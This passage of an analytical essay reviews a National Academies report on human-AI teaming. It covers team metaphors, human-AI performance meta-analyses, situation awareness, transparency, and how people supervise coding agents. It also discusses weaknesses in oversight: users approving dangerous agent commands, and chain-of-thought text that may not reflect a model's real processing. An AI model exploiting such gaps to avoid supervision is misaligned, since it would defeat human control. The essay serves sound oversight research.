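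The committee's answer about control is better. It rejects the idea that members of a team must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority, and points to the military's long history of working with animals. A dog and its handler are a team even though the handler gives the orders, so a teammate can be a subordinate. But Shneiderman's worry is about what users will infer from the word "teammate", and the committee's own remarks support it. The committee notes that people attribute human qualities to Roombas, cars and Alexa, and it calls human-like design features misleading. In its reply, it cites no experiment on whether the word changes how people use a system.

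The committee disputes the fourth premise, arguing that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, and that more than three decades of research on teams can show designers how to provide it. This seems to be the best reason for keeping the team metaphor. Someone designing a teammate has to ask what the system should do when its user falls behind, a question that someone designing a supertool might never consider. However, the committee also lists as a research gap whether models of human or animal teams are appropriate for human-AI teams at all, so the metaphor's benefit to designers was mostly a hope in 2022.

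The committee defends the team metaphor for research and design, while Shneiderman is largely concerned with what users come to believe. Much of the dispute is therefore resolved if designers use the metaphor but don't present it to users. For example, a company could apply research on teamwork and still sell its product as a tool.

Some definitions of a human-AI team rule out that compromise. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, cite criteria by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues under which people must regard the AI system as an independent entity. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) likewise includes the perception of AI as a teammate in the definition, because that perception separates teaming from tool use. For a system to count as a teammate, such definitions require its users to hold a belief that Shneiderman considers a mistake.

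In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) propose "sidekick" as an alternative to "tool" and "teammate". Shneiderman would probably not be satisfied, since it is one of the words he had said might mislead people.

### Why the person stays in charge

The two sides agree that people should have authority over AI. Both the National Academies committee and Shneiderman quote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, which the committee also quotes, the directive requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not real-time control.

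The committee gives an ethical and a practical reason for putting people in charge. People are legally and morally accountable for their actions, and they work more effectively when highly engaged. The practical reason is weaker, because a person can be engaged without being in charge, as a copilot usually is.

The National Academies committee also wants research on AI that manages teams by assembling them, swapping members in and out, and warning of conflicting goals. If software assigns someone to a team, that person is not in charge of the software in any everyday sense, although a commander above them both might be.

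The 2019 NATO list, by Boardman and Butcher, is more specific about what authority requires. They describe meaningful human control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence AI systems and enable the best possible operational outcomes. According to the National Academies, they concluded that a person needs:

1. freedom of choice;
2. the ability to affect the system's behavior;
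3. time to engage with the system and change its behavior;
4. sufficient understanding of the situation;
5. the ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it.

Suppose an air-defense system gives an officer 20 seconds to cancel a launch. The cancel button meets the second condition. But if the officer needs 30 seconds to find out what the radar has detected, he or she can't understand the situation in time to decide whether to cancel. Training and better displays might make 20 seconds enough.

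The NATO definition also links control to the best outcomes, but when an AI system is more accurate than the person in charge of it, the person's interventions may make the result worse.

### Whether teams outperform their members

The National Academies committee writes that an effective human-AI team performs better than either the person or the AI system alone, but expects this only under its four conditions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests the general claim with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data.

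Both analyses measure differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
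| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In 2026, the comparison with the better of the two uses only the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested AI alone. The shortfall looks larger in 2026 than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap (−0.52 to −0.18 in 2026 and −0.39 to −0.07 in 2024), so the figures don't show that combinations are getting worse. The 2026 analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, and many of its experiments probably used models that were already old when it was published.

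The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the estimated effect of combining people and AI was negative (−0.27) on tasks where people chose among fixed options. It was positive (+0.19) on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but that estimate rested on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

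It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI system on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
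| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This supports the committee's argument for teams as long as people remain better at handling novel situations. As AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, and medical diagnosis may already. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Ethan Goh and colleagues found in 2024 that physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

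A defender of teaming could reply that most of these pairs were not teams. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, so they depended little on each other. The analysis also left out tasks that neither could do alone, where the committee would expect a team to be most useful. This reply is partly fair, but if "effective team" simply means one that beats its members, no experiment could count against the committee's claim.

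A better test is whether dividing the work helps. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain (+0.22) was not statistically significant. In 2026, with more studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labor was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. They call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

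Combinations can also succeed without such a division. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a language model revised a conventional optimization program's recommendations, and a person then made the final decision. This scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, in which the person or the language model worked alone from the program's recommendations.

Practice may explain some of the variation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the 74 papers from the 2024 study and finds that most of the research overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. People and AI performed somewhat better together in studies that gave this feedback, although the evidence is tentative. Without feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable.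 A military crew would normally train together before anyone judged its performance.

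## Situation awareness and how automation erodes it

A person who doesn't know what is going on can add little to an AI system's work. The National Academies committee discusses knowing what is going on as situation awareness, a term Endsley defined in a 1988 paper.

### The three levels

Endsley's definition has three levels. Suppose an officer in an air operations center is responsible for refueling aircraft in flight. Four fighters are due to meet a tanker on their way to a target, and a thunderstorm is moving toward the meeting point.

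1. **Perception.** The officer sees the storm on the weather display and notices that the tanker has moved to a new area, which adds 20 minutes to the fighters' flight.
2. **Comprehension.** The fighters had planned to arrive with 25 minutes of fuel above their reserves. She realizes that they will now have only five.
3. **Projection.** Each fighter takes about five minutes to refuel, so the third and fourth will be using their reserves while they wait. She sends a second tanker.

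If she failed at any of these levels, the fighters would run short of fuel, but the remedy would depend on the level. If she never saw the tanker move, a more prominent alert might help. If she saw it move but didn't think about fuel, an alert would only repeat what she already knew, and a display that calculates the fuel for her would be more useful.

### Mental models, team awareness and shared awareness

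A mental model is lasting knowledge, while situation awareness is a picture of the present. The officer knew before her shift how fast fighters burn fuel and that tankers avoid storms. This knowledge helps her interpret what she sees, but it doesn't keep her picture current. She might know exactly how the planning software chooses a new refueling area and still not know that it chose one ten minutes ago.

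The National Academies committee expects tasks to shift between people and AI systems during an operation. People could learn a fixed division of work once, but when it shifts they will have to keep track of who is doing what as part of their situation awareness.

The committee also distinguishes team awareness from shared awareness. A team has good awareness if every member knows what their job requires. If the refueling officer needs to know about a storm but only the weather officer does, the team's awareness is poor. Shared awareness covers only the information that two or more members need. The refueling officer and the strike planner both need to know when the fighters will reach the target, but the planner doesn't need the tanker's fuel figures, and giving every member all the information would overload them.

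Teammates can also share a wrong understanding of the situation. If the arrival time has changed but the officer and the planner are both still using the original one, they will coordinate smoothly, and neither will have a reason to check it.

Multi-domain operations make situation awareness harder to maintain. The committee points out that commanders may quickly assemble teams of people who have never worked together, use different terms, work different shifts and hold different security clearances. An enemy may also corrupt the data that both people and AI systems rely on, which could give a whole team the same false picture. The committee therefore wants research on helping people detect such attacks.

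### Measuring awareness by stopping the simulation

Endsley measures situation awareness mainly with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. A researcher stops a simulation at a random moment, hides the displays and asks the operator about all three levels. The refueling officer might have to say where the tanker is, how much spare fuel the fighters have and which of them will run short first. The researcher then compares her answers with the simulation's record and resumes the run.

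The method gives a score that doesn't depend on whether the mission succeeds. It also avoids asking people to rate their own awareness, which they may misjudge because someone who has missed an event usually doesn't know it.

But hiding the displays makes the assessment partly a memory test. An officer who can look up the tanker's position in two seconds may sensibly choose not to memorize it. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and measures how long the operator takes to answer.

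Researchers also cannot freeze a real battle to measure situation awareness. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, looked for a measure that would not interrupt the work. They recorded electrical brain activity from 29 people and changes in blood oxygen in the brain from 24 as they performed a complex task and monitored automation.

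### How closely awareness and performance are linked

The National Academies committee calls situation awareness critical to effective performance. Its main evidence is a 2021 review by Endsley, which found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, some of them in military operations and aviation. This count doesn't show how strong the link is or how many other studies failed to find one.

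A meta-analysis by Bakdash and colleagues (2021), mostly psychologists at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a less favorable estimate. Across 678 effects from 77 papers, the average correlation between awareness and performance is 0.26, which means differences in awareness account for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. The average was medium or lower for every one of the ten measures they examined, so the result is hard to attribute to poor measures. Bakdash and colleagues warn that improving people's awareness may not meaningfully improve their performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024, describes the association as moderate and positive.

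So awareness seems to help, but "critical" is too strong for the average task. The link may be weak partly because performance also depends on other things. The refueling officer could understand the situation perfectly and have no second tanker to send, or miss the storm and be saved by a pilot who had spare fuel. Awareness may also matter a great deal when something breaks but little otherwise. Research on automation failures provides some evidence for this.

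### The out-of-the-loop problem

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested one explanation for the out-of-the-loop problem in a 1995 experiment on planning routes for a car. An expert system, which is software that applies rules taken from human experts, helped the participants to different degrees. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

1. The participant decided alone.
2. The system made recommendations.
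3. The system acted if the participant agreed.
4. The system acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The system did everything.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide. They perceived the information about as well as people who did the task manually, but they understood less of what it meant. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

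Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it. This suggests that making supervisors watch the screen more carefully would not be enough, because the participants had apparently been watching.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, illustrate the problem with two airline accidents of the 1980s. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, an engine gradually lost power while the autopilot compensated, so the crew didn't notice. When the autopilot could no longer hold the aircraft steady, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. At Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 tried to take off with the flaps and slats in the wrong position. The automatic warning that should have alerted them failed, and all but one person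 on board died.

The Detroit crash raises a doubt about the 1951 advice from Fitts's group that machines should monitor people. The pilots were flying the aircraft themselves and only the checking was automatic, but according to Kaber and Endsley, they had come to rely on the warning.

In the same paper, Kaber and Endsley report an experiment with 30 students and ten levels of automation. The students had to eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen. More boxes appeared than anyone could handle, so the students also needed a strategy. Each student did four 10-minute trials. In two of them, the experimenters simulated three automation failures, each leaving the student in manual control for a minute. In the other two, they froze the simulation three times and asked the student questions.

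The students handled the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out. They did worse when they and the computer worked out strategies jointly. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a longer account of this line of research, reports that automation that carried out decisions helped only while it worked, and made recovery harder when it failed. It also reports that the students' awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because this left them more time to watch the screen.

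Less control therefore doesn't always mean less awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) describes earlier results on how much to automate as "somewhat mixed". Two years later, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found a clearer pattern. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was greatest when automation chose actions as well as analyzing information. This analysis supports the committee's concern better than the 47 studies do, because it deals with the moments when a supervisor has to step in.

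### What people and AI systems need to know about each other

The National Academies committee set seven research objectives on situation awareness. One concerns people's awareness of the AI system, including its goals, its current task, the quality of its data, its confidence and what it will do next. In the refueling example, the officer needs to know that the software has moved the tanker and whether it is about to do so again. The committee expects people to get much of this information from displays.

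Another of the committee's research objectives is to determine whether an AI system would work better if it tracked the state of its human teammates. If planning software detected that the officer was overloaded, for example, it could hold back minor messages or take over a routine task. The committee also asks how people would learn that the system had changed its behavior in response. If the software took over more work without telling the officer whenever she seemed tired, she would have one more thing to keep track of when she was least able to do so.

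The committee also wants research on AI self-awareness, by which it means only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities. It notes in a footnote that the term does not imply consciousness. A system with this ability could attach accurate confidence levels to its answers or call for a person before reaching the limits of its competence. But people most need the warning in situations unlike those the system was built or trained for, where its estimate of its own reliability is also likely to be poor.

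The remaining problem is overseeing systems that act too fast, or handle too much data, for anyone to check each action in time. Under on-the-loop control, a person oversees such a system and can change or stop its behavior. For example, software defending a military network might block thousands of suspicious connections a minute, too many for its supervisor to review. After ten minutes, she might notice that the software is also cutting off a field hospital, and then change the rule or turn the software off.

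This supervisor needs a different kind of awareness from the refueling officer's. Knowing about any single connection helps her little. She needs to know what the software is trying to do, whether conditions have changed since someone set its rules, and how quickly harm would build up. The committee asks for methods of providing such awareness and states that nobody expects people to step in before the first error. On-the-loop control therefore suits only situations where an organization can tolerate the errors that happen before a person reacts. It might be acceptable for blocking network traffic but would be much harder to justify for firing missiles.

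### Whether "situation awareness" explains anything

Some researchers doubt that the concept of situation awareness explains why people fail. John Flach warned in 1995 that it could become circular. An investigator might say that a pilot made a mistake because she lost situation awareness, then cite the mistake as evidence that she lost it.

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called situation awareness and complacency "folk models". They argued that such terms replace one broad label with another instead of identifying a psychological mechanism, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to too many cases. Dekker has also argued that "loss of situation awareness" often describes only the gap between what an investigator knows afterward and what the crew knew at the time.

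Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is a continuous diagnosis of the state of a changing world, which researchers can check against the world's actual state. They pointed to a large body of experiments that measure awareness through behavior, physiology and people's own reports, and argued that awareness is distinct from performance. For example, a driver who follows spoken directions may arrive on time without knowing where she is.

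The charge of circularity doesn't hold in experiments where researchers freeze a simulation, because they score the operator's awareness before they know how the task will turn out. The weak correlation that Bakdash and colleagues found between awareness and performance also counts against circularity, since two measures of the same thing should correlate almost perfectly. But the weak correlation also makes the concept less useful for predicting performance.

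The reply is weaker for accident investigations, because investigators cannot pause a flight to question the crew. They can sometimes tell from a cockpit recording what the crew believed. Without such evidence, saying that the crew lost awareness adds nothing to the account of what they did.

### Awareness as a property of the whole system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2006, in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Each part holds different information and passes it on when another part needs it. Teammates need compatible awareness, in which their different pictures fit together, more than identical pictures. If the planning software has the tanker's position and the refueling officer gets it in time, the system is aware of the position, even if she couldn't have recalled it a minute earlier.

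Endsley objected that a display can contain information without understanding it. This is convincing for a map on a screen, but less so for software that calculates which fighters will run short of fuel. The National Academies committee partly agrees with the rival account, since it writes that AI systems will need their own situation awareness.

The two accounts differ on how to interpret an officer's low score when researchers freeze the simulation to test her. For Endsley, it shows a problem with her understanding. For Stanton and Salmon, it may not matter if the system gives her the information when she needs it. Whether it matters probably depends on how much time she would have to look things up and whether she could tell that the software was wrong, because even when knowledge is spread across people and machines, someone has to be able to notice a false entry.

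### How people supervise language-model agents

Coding agents now provide a large body of evidence on how people supervise AI outside the laboratory. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes, runs and edits software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people used it in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent at any time.

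| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

As people gain experience, they tend to move from approving each step to on-the-loop control. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring actively. The news site The Decoder was more skeptical, writing that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, but more than 90 percent of turns still go uninterrupted. Experienced users may also interrupt more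 because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who have stopped reviewing individual actions can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise even if they paid less attention overall.

The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that they understood something about the work. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, which a user can often notice without following the work. Logs record only the interruptions that happened, not what users missed. Freezing a session and asking the user what the agent was doing and what it would do next would measure awareness directly.

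Having a person approve every step doesn't guarantee awareness either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

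Decades of research on monitoring would predict that decline. The low overall rate is harder to interpret, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support a new product setting that replaces most requests with an automated check. Still, the result seriously weakens the view that a person clicking "approve" is proof of human control.

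The study recorded only whether the testers approved the command, so saying they did so because they had lost situation awareness would be the circular explanation Flach warned about. Some may not have read the command (a failure of perception), others may have read it without seeing the danger (a failure of comprehension), and some may have understood it and not cared. The three levels are useful here for deciding what to ask the testers next, since better wording would help someone who misunderstood the command but not someone who had stopped reading.

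Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, a much higher rate than for single commands. A plan supports projection because it shows what the agent intends to do, which a single command doesn't. The gap suggests that supervisors may have more to contribute before the work starts than during a long series of small approvals, though it isn't a fair test of attention, since people can reject a plan over taste.

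The agent's pauses resemble what the committee called AI self-awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. This is some evidence that an agent can recognize when it needs a person, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The count also leaves out the cases that would matter most to a supervisor, when the agent should have stopped but didn't.

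## Transparency and explanation

The National Academies committee calls an AI system transparent if people can understand and predict it, and divides transparency into two parts. Display transparency is real-time information that lets a user understand and predict the system's actions. Explainability is the system's ability to give reasons for an output, usually after producing it.

In the refueling example, a transparent display might show that the software will move the tanker again if the storm keeps turning north, which improves the officer's situation awareness during the mission. An explanation, which she might read after her shift, could state that the software treats any storm within 50 miles as a hazard. This improves her mental model, so next time she will expect the tanker to move when a storm gets that close.

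The committee thinks people in fast-moving operations will mostly have to rely on displays to make decisions. Explanations can affect a decision directly when there is time to read them, such as when a planner reviews a recommended course of action the day before a mission.

Machine learning makes both transparency and explanation more important. Training can teach people how a fixed program behaves, but their knowledge of a system that keeps learning can go out of date. The committee considers such gaps in people's mental models inevitable and wants displays and explanations to compensate for them.

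### What a system should reveal

The committee drew on seven sources to list what a system should reveal, and sorted the list mostly by Endsley's three levels of awareness. The table condenses the list from the National Academies prepublication copy and applies it to the refueling software.

| Kind of information | What the system should reveal | The refueling software |
|---|---|---|
| Status (perception) | Its goals, mode, plan, progress and errors, and the data it is using | It is moving the tanker away from a storm, based on an hour-old forecast |
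| Understandability (comprehension) | Its reasons, its limits, how it might err and how confident it is | It puts the tanker's safety ahead of the fighters' fuel, and it handles fast-moving storms badly |
| Predictability (projection) | Its planned actions, their likely results and its ability to handle what comes next | It will move the tanker again in 15 minutes, which will cost the fighters more fuel |
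| Track record | Its past performance and reliability | Three of its last 50 moves left aircraft short of fuel |
| Teamwork | Who is doing what, how each teammate is coping and how one task affects others | It chooses the refueling area, and the officer decides whether to send a second tanker |

The age of the forecast may be the most useful item here, because it lets the officer question the software's assessment of the situation without knowing how the software works.

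The list combines earlier proposals and isn't a tested design. Of its seven sources, one is Endsley's own work, one is a report from her former Air Force office, and one was co-written by committee member John Lee. A screen that showed everything on the list would probably overwhelm the officer. The committee found that transparency experiments varied widely in the information they displayed, and it asked for research on which kinds are worth showing.

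### Experiments on display transparency

The committee gives detailed figures for one experiment, which Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, ran with participants who played the operator of a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defense research organization, describes the task:

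1. The participant monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant.
2. The participant received a mission, and a software agent recommended Plan A over Plan B.
3. The participant compared the plans on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, then accepted Plan A or chose Plan B. The agent was sometimes wrong.

The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only the plan. The next added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a diagram. The highest also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

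| What the display showed | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding the agent's reasoning helped participants accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding uncertainty made a clear difference only in rejecting bad advice. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no more workload with the fuller displays. They reported more trust in the agent's decisions with the fullest display than with the plan alone.

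These results are encouraging, but according to Bhaskara, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so a participant who read it carefully could find the mistake. Outside the laboratory, a system often gives bad advice because its information or calculations are wrong, and a display that accurately reported them would contain the same errors.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tests this harder case. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the missions, a more transparent display showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores, including its mistakes. For example, if the software had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph of the software's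 calculations.

With this display, the students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. However, they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the software. To catch an omission, they had to compare the graph with the map, and many apparently didn't look closely enough.

More information can also do harm. Bhaskara reviews a study by Julia Wright and colleagues in which people guiding a convoy accepted bad advice less often when the agent gave its reason for a route change, such as dense fog. The benefit disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report.

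Bhaskara found that only one of five early studies measured situation awareness. In that study, by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, displaying predicted outcomes improved people's understanding and projection, but the improvement was no longer clear once the display also showed uncertainty. None of the five tested whether transparency improved people's mental models. Researchers had shown that some displays improve decisions, but had hardly tested the theory that they do so by improving awareness.

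The National Academies committee finds broader support in a 2022 textbook by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, which reviewed 15 studies and found that transparency significantly reduced the harm from being out of the loop. The evidence on workload is mixed. The committee cites one study in which information about uncertainty increased workload and five in which more transparency did not. Jessie Chen, who led the development of the three-level model of transparency behind much of this research, was an author of all five. The 2024 experiment, which found lower workload, is useful partly because a different group ran it.

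### Showing how confident a system is

A system can be uncertain about several things at once. The committee separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next and about whether a decision will work. In the refueling example, the forecast might be old, the software's estimate of the storm's strength might be wrong, the storm might turn, and a second tanker might still arrive too late. The officer can't tell which of these to check from a single figure such as "70 percent confident".

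The committee cites a 1994 paper by Endsley and Esin Kiris as evidence that the way a display shows confidence affects how long people take to decide. Their 1993 technical report, *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, describes an experiment on this with 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students. Participants made ten air-combat decisions and six driving decisions. Each time, a simulated expert system offered three options, and the display showed the system's confidence in each option in one of four ways or not at all.

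| How the display showed confidence | Average decision time |
|---|---|
| High, medium or low | 10.0 seconds |
| Ranks (1, 2 or 3) | 12.3 seconds |
| Not shown | 12.9 seconds |
| Bars, like thermometers | 14.0 seconds |
| Percentages | 14.7 seconds |

Only the words "high", "medium" and "low" produced an average significantly different from that of the display without confidence information. None of the formats led people to choose better options. In the combat task, students picked an inferior option 42 percent of the time, although they knew nothing about air combat and most could see which option the system favored. Endsley and Kiris suggested that the students either didn't trust the system or didn't care about the outcome. The two researchers questioned whether displays should show probabilities at all, and recommended verbal categories if speed mattered.

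They also describe an experiment by Stephen Selcon, who found in 1990 that showing people probabilities sped up their decisions only when one option was clearly more likely to be right. When the probabilities were similar, people decided more slowly than when they saw no probabilities. The National Academies committee instead writes that decisions in this experiment took longer when confidence was high. The earlier account is easier to believe, since two options with similar probabilities are hard to choose between.

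In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent. When the software was somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice. These effects roughly canceled out, so the labels brought no overall benefit.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter of pilots dealing with aircraft icing. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. When low-confidence advice is right 60 percent of the time, rejecting it is usually a mistake. A confidence display may therefore help most when low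 confidence means the advice is probably wrong, because otherwise the person still has to work out which advice to reject.

### Before, during or after the action

Endsley and Christopher Miller, who both served on the committee, disagree about when people should get information about an AI system. Endsley argues that operators' mental models will become outdated as AI systems learn, so operators will need more information in real time. Miller argues that people in demanding military work will be too busy to absorb it. Heavy workload is usually why an organization automates a task. He would provide the information earlier, in training and planning, or later, in debriefings.

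Two older experiments described by Endsley and Kiris give some support to each side. In 1985, R. B. Hall found that people who had studied an expert system's rules in detail needed fewer queries to work out why it had made a diagnosis, which favors teaching people beforehand. A year later, Anthony Aretz and colleagues found that pilots in a simulator performed worse when they had to request advice from an expert system, because asking took effort. When the advice appeared automatically, they did better than pilots without any advice. So people can use some information during a busy task if they don't have to ask for it, although this experiment tested advice, not explanations of it.

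The finding that transparent displays rarely slow people down also seems to favor Endsley, but it comes mostly from studies of people who were not overloaded. In the 2024 experiment, the students had up to 25 seconds for each decision and no other task. Miller's objection is about operators who have several tasks and less time.

The best time to give operators information probably depends on what it is. A briefing before the shift can cover how the software chooses a refueling area, but not where it has just moved the tanker. Software that changes is harder to explain in advance. The committee notes that developers can update a system remotely with little notice to its operators. A briefing could cover an update installed overnight, but not what a system learns during the mission.

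Chen and colleagues suggested that, as a compromise in urgent situations, the display could leave out the reasoning and show only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. Nobody had tested this idea when Bhaskara reviewed the research in 2017.

### How an explanation can raise trust without informing anyone

The National Academies committee uses a model by John Lee and Katrina See to show that explanations affect trust in three ways:

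- **Affective:** The explanation makes the person feel safe or well treated.
- **Analogic:** The explanation sounds like one from somebody the person already trusts. A system that talks like a pilot gets some of the trust people give to pilots.
- **Analytic:** The person follows the reasoning and judges whether it is sound.

Only analytic trust depends on the content of the reasoning. Suppose the refueling software reports that it moved the tanker "to preserve mission effectiveness in view of convective activity". The officer already knows about the storm, so she learns nothing, but the professional wording may still make her more confident in the software. The committee cites studies by Malin Eiband and colleagues and by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues as evidence that explanations with no meaningful new information can lead people to rely too much on a system.

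Judging a system's reasoning also takes time, and a typical user may be unable to do it, while a reassuring tone takes no effort to absorb. The committee expects people to be encouraged to treat a system as human if it says "I", has a voice or responds to questions. This may affect their trust whether or not the designers intended it. Calibrating trust, or matching it to what a system can do, therefore requires more than adding explanations.

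Military secrecy can also limit what the software explains. If it moved the tanker because of a classified report that the officer isn't cleared to read, it would have to withhold the reason or give an incomplete one. The committee wrote that the effects on users were unknown.

### From rule traces to black boxes

Early AI systems could explain themselves fairly directly. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, explained a conclusion by listing the rules it had used. A similar refueling program might print:

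1. A storm is within 50 miles of the tanker, so the refueling area is unsafe.
2. The area is unsafe, so look for the nearest safe one.
3. The nearest safe area is to the west, so move the tanker west.

This explanation is accurate because it lists the steps the program followed. If the officer thinks 50 miles is too cautious, she knows exactly which rule to challenge. But the list doesn't explain why the software didn't choose an area to the east, which she may have wanted to know. According to the committee, such traces helped users trust and understand the programs but reflected a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation. The longest traces included all of the system's reasoning, and Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues called them "soliloquies".

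The main problem in explaining MYCIN was making a true explanation useful. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, added the more basic problem of knowing whether an explanation is true. A network's behavior comes from a very large number of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand, so there are no rules to list. The committee compares explaining such a system to explaining how to ride a bicycle. Engineers can build a second, simpler account of what the network seems to be doing, but that account can be wrong even when the network's answer is right.

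The committee accepts that a deep causal explanation of some systems may be impossible. It says the practical question may then be when it is justified to use them. One alternative, which Cynthia Rudin supports, is to use models simple enough for people to interpret directly. This is realistic when a simple model performs well enough, but it would rule out language models.

### Whether language models' reasoning is an explanation

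Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text doesn't fit neatly into either of the committee's categories. It resembles the explanation that the committee wanted, since it gives reasons in plain language and a user can ask about it. But it comes before the answer, so a supervisor could read it in real time like a display, although it can be very long.

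A chain of thought also falls between MYCIN's trace and an explanation someone adds afterward. The model uses the text to produce its answer, but much of the processing happens inside the network, and the text may not reflect it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites an argument by Levy and colleagues that the text is better seen as a record of the computation's state than as a message to a reader.

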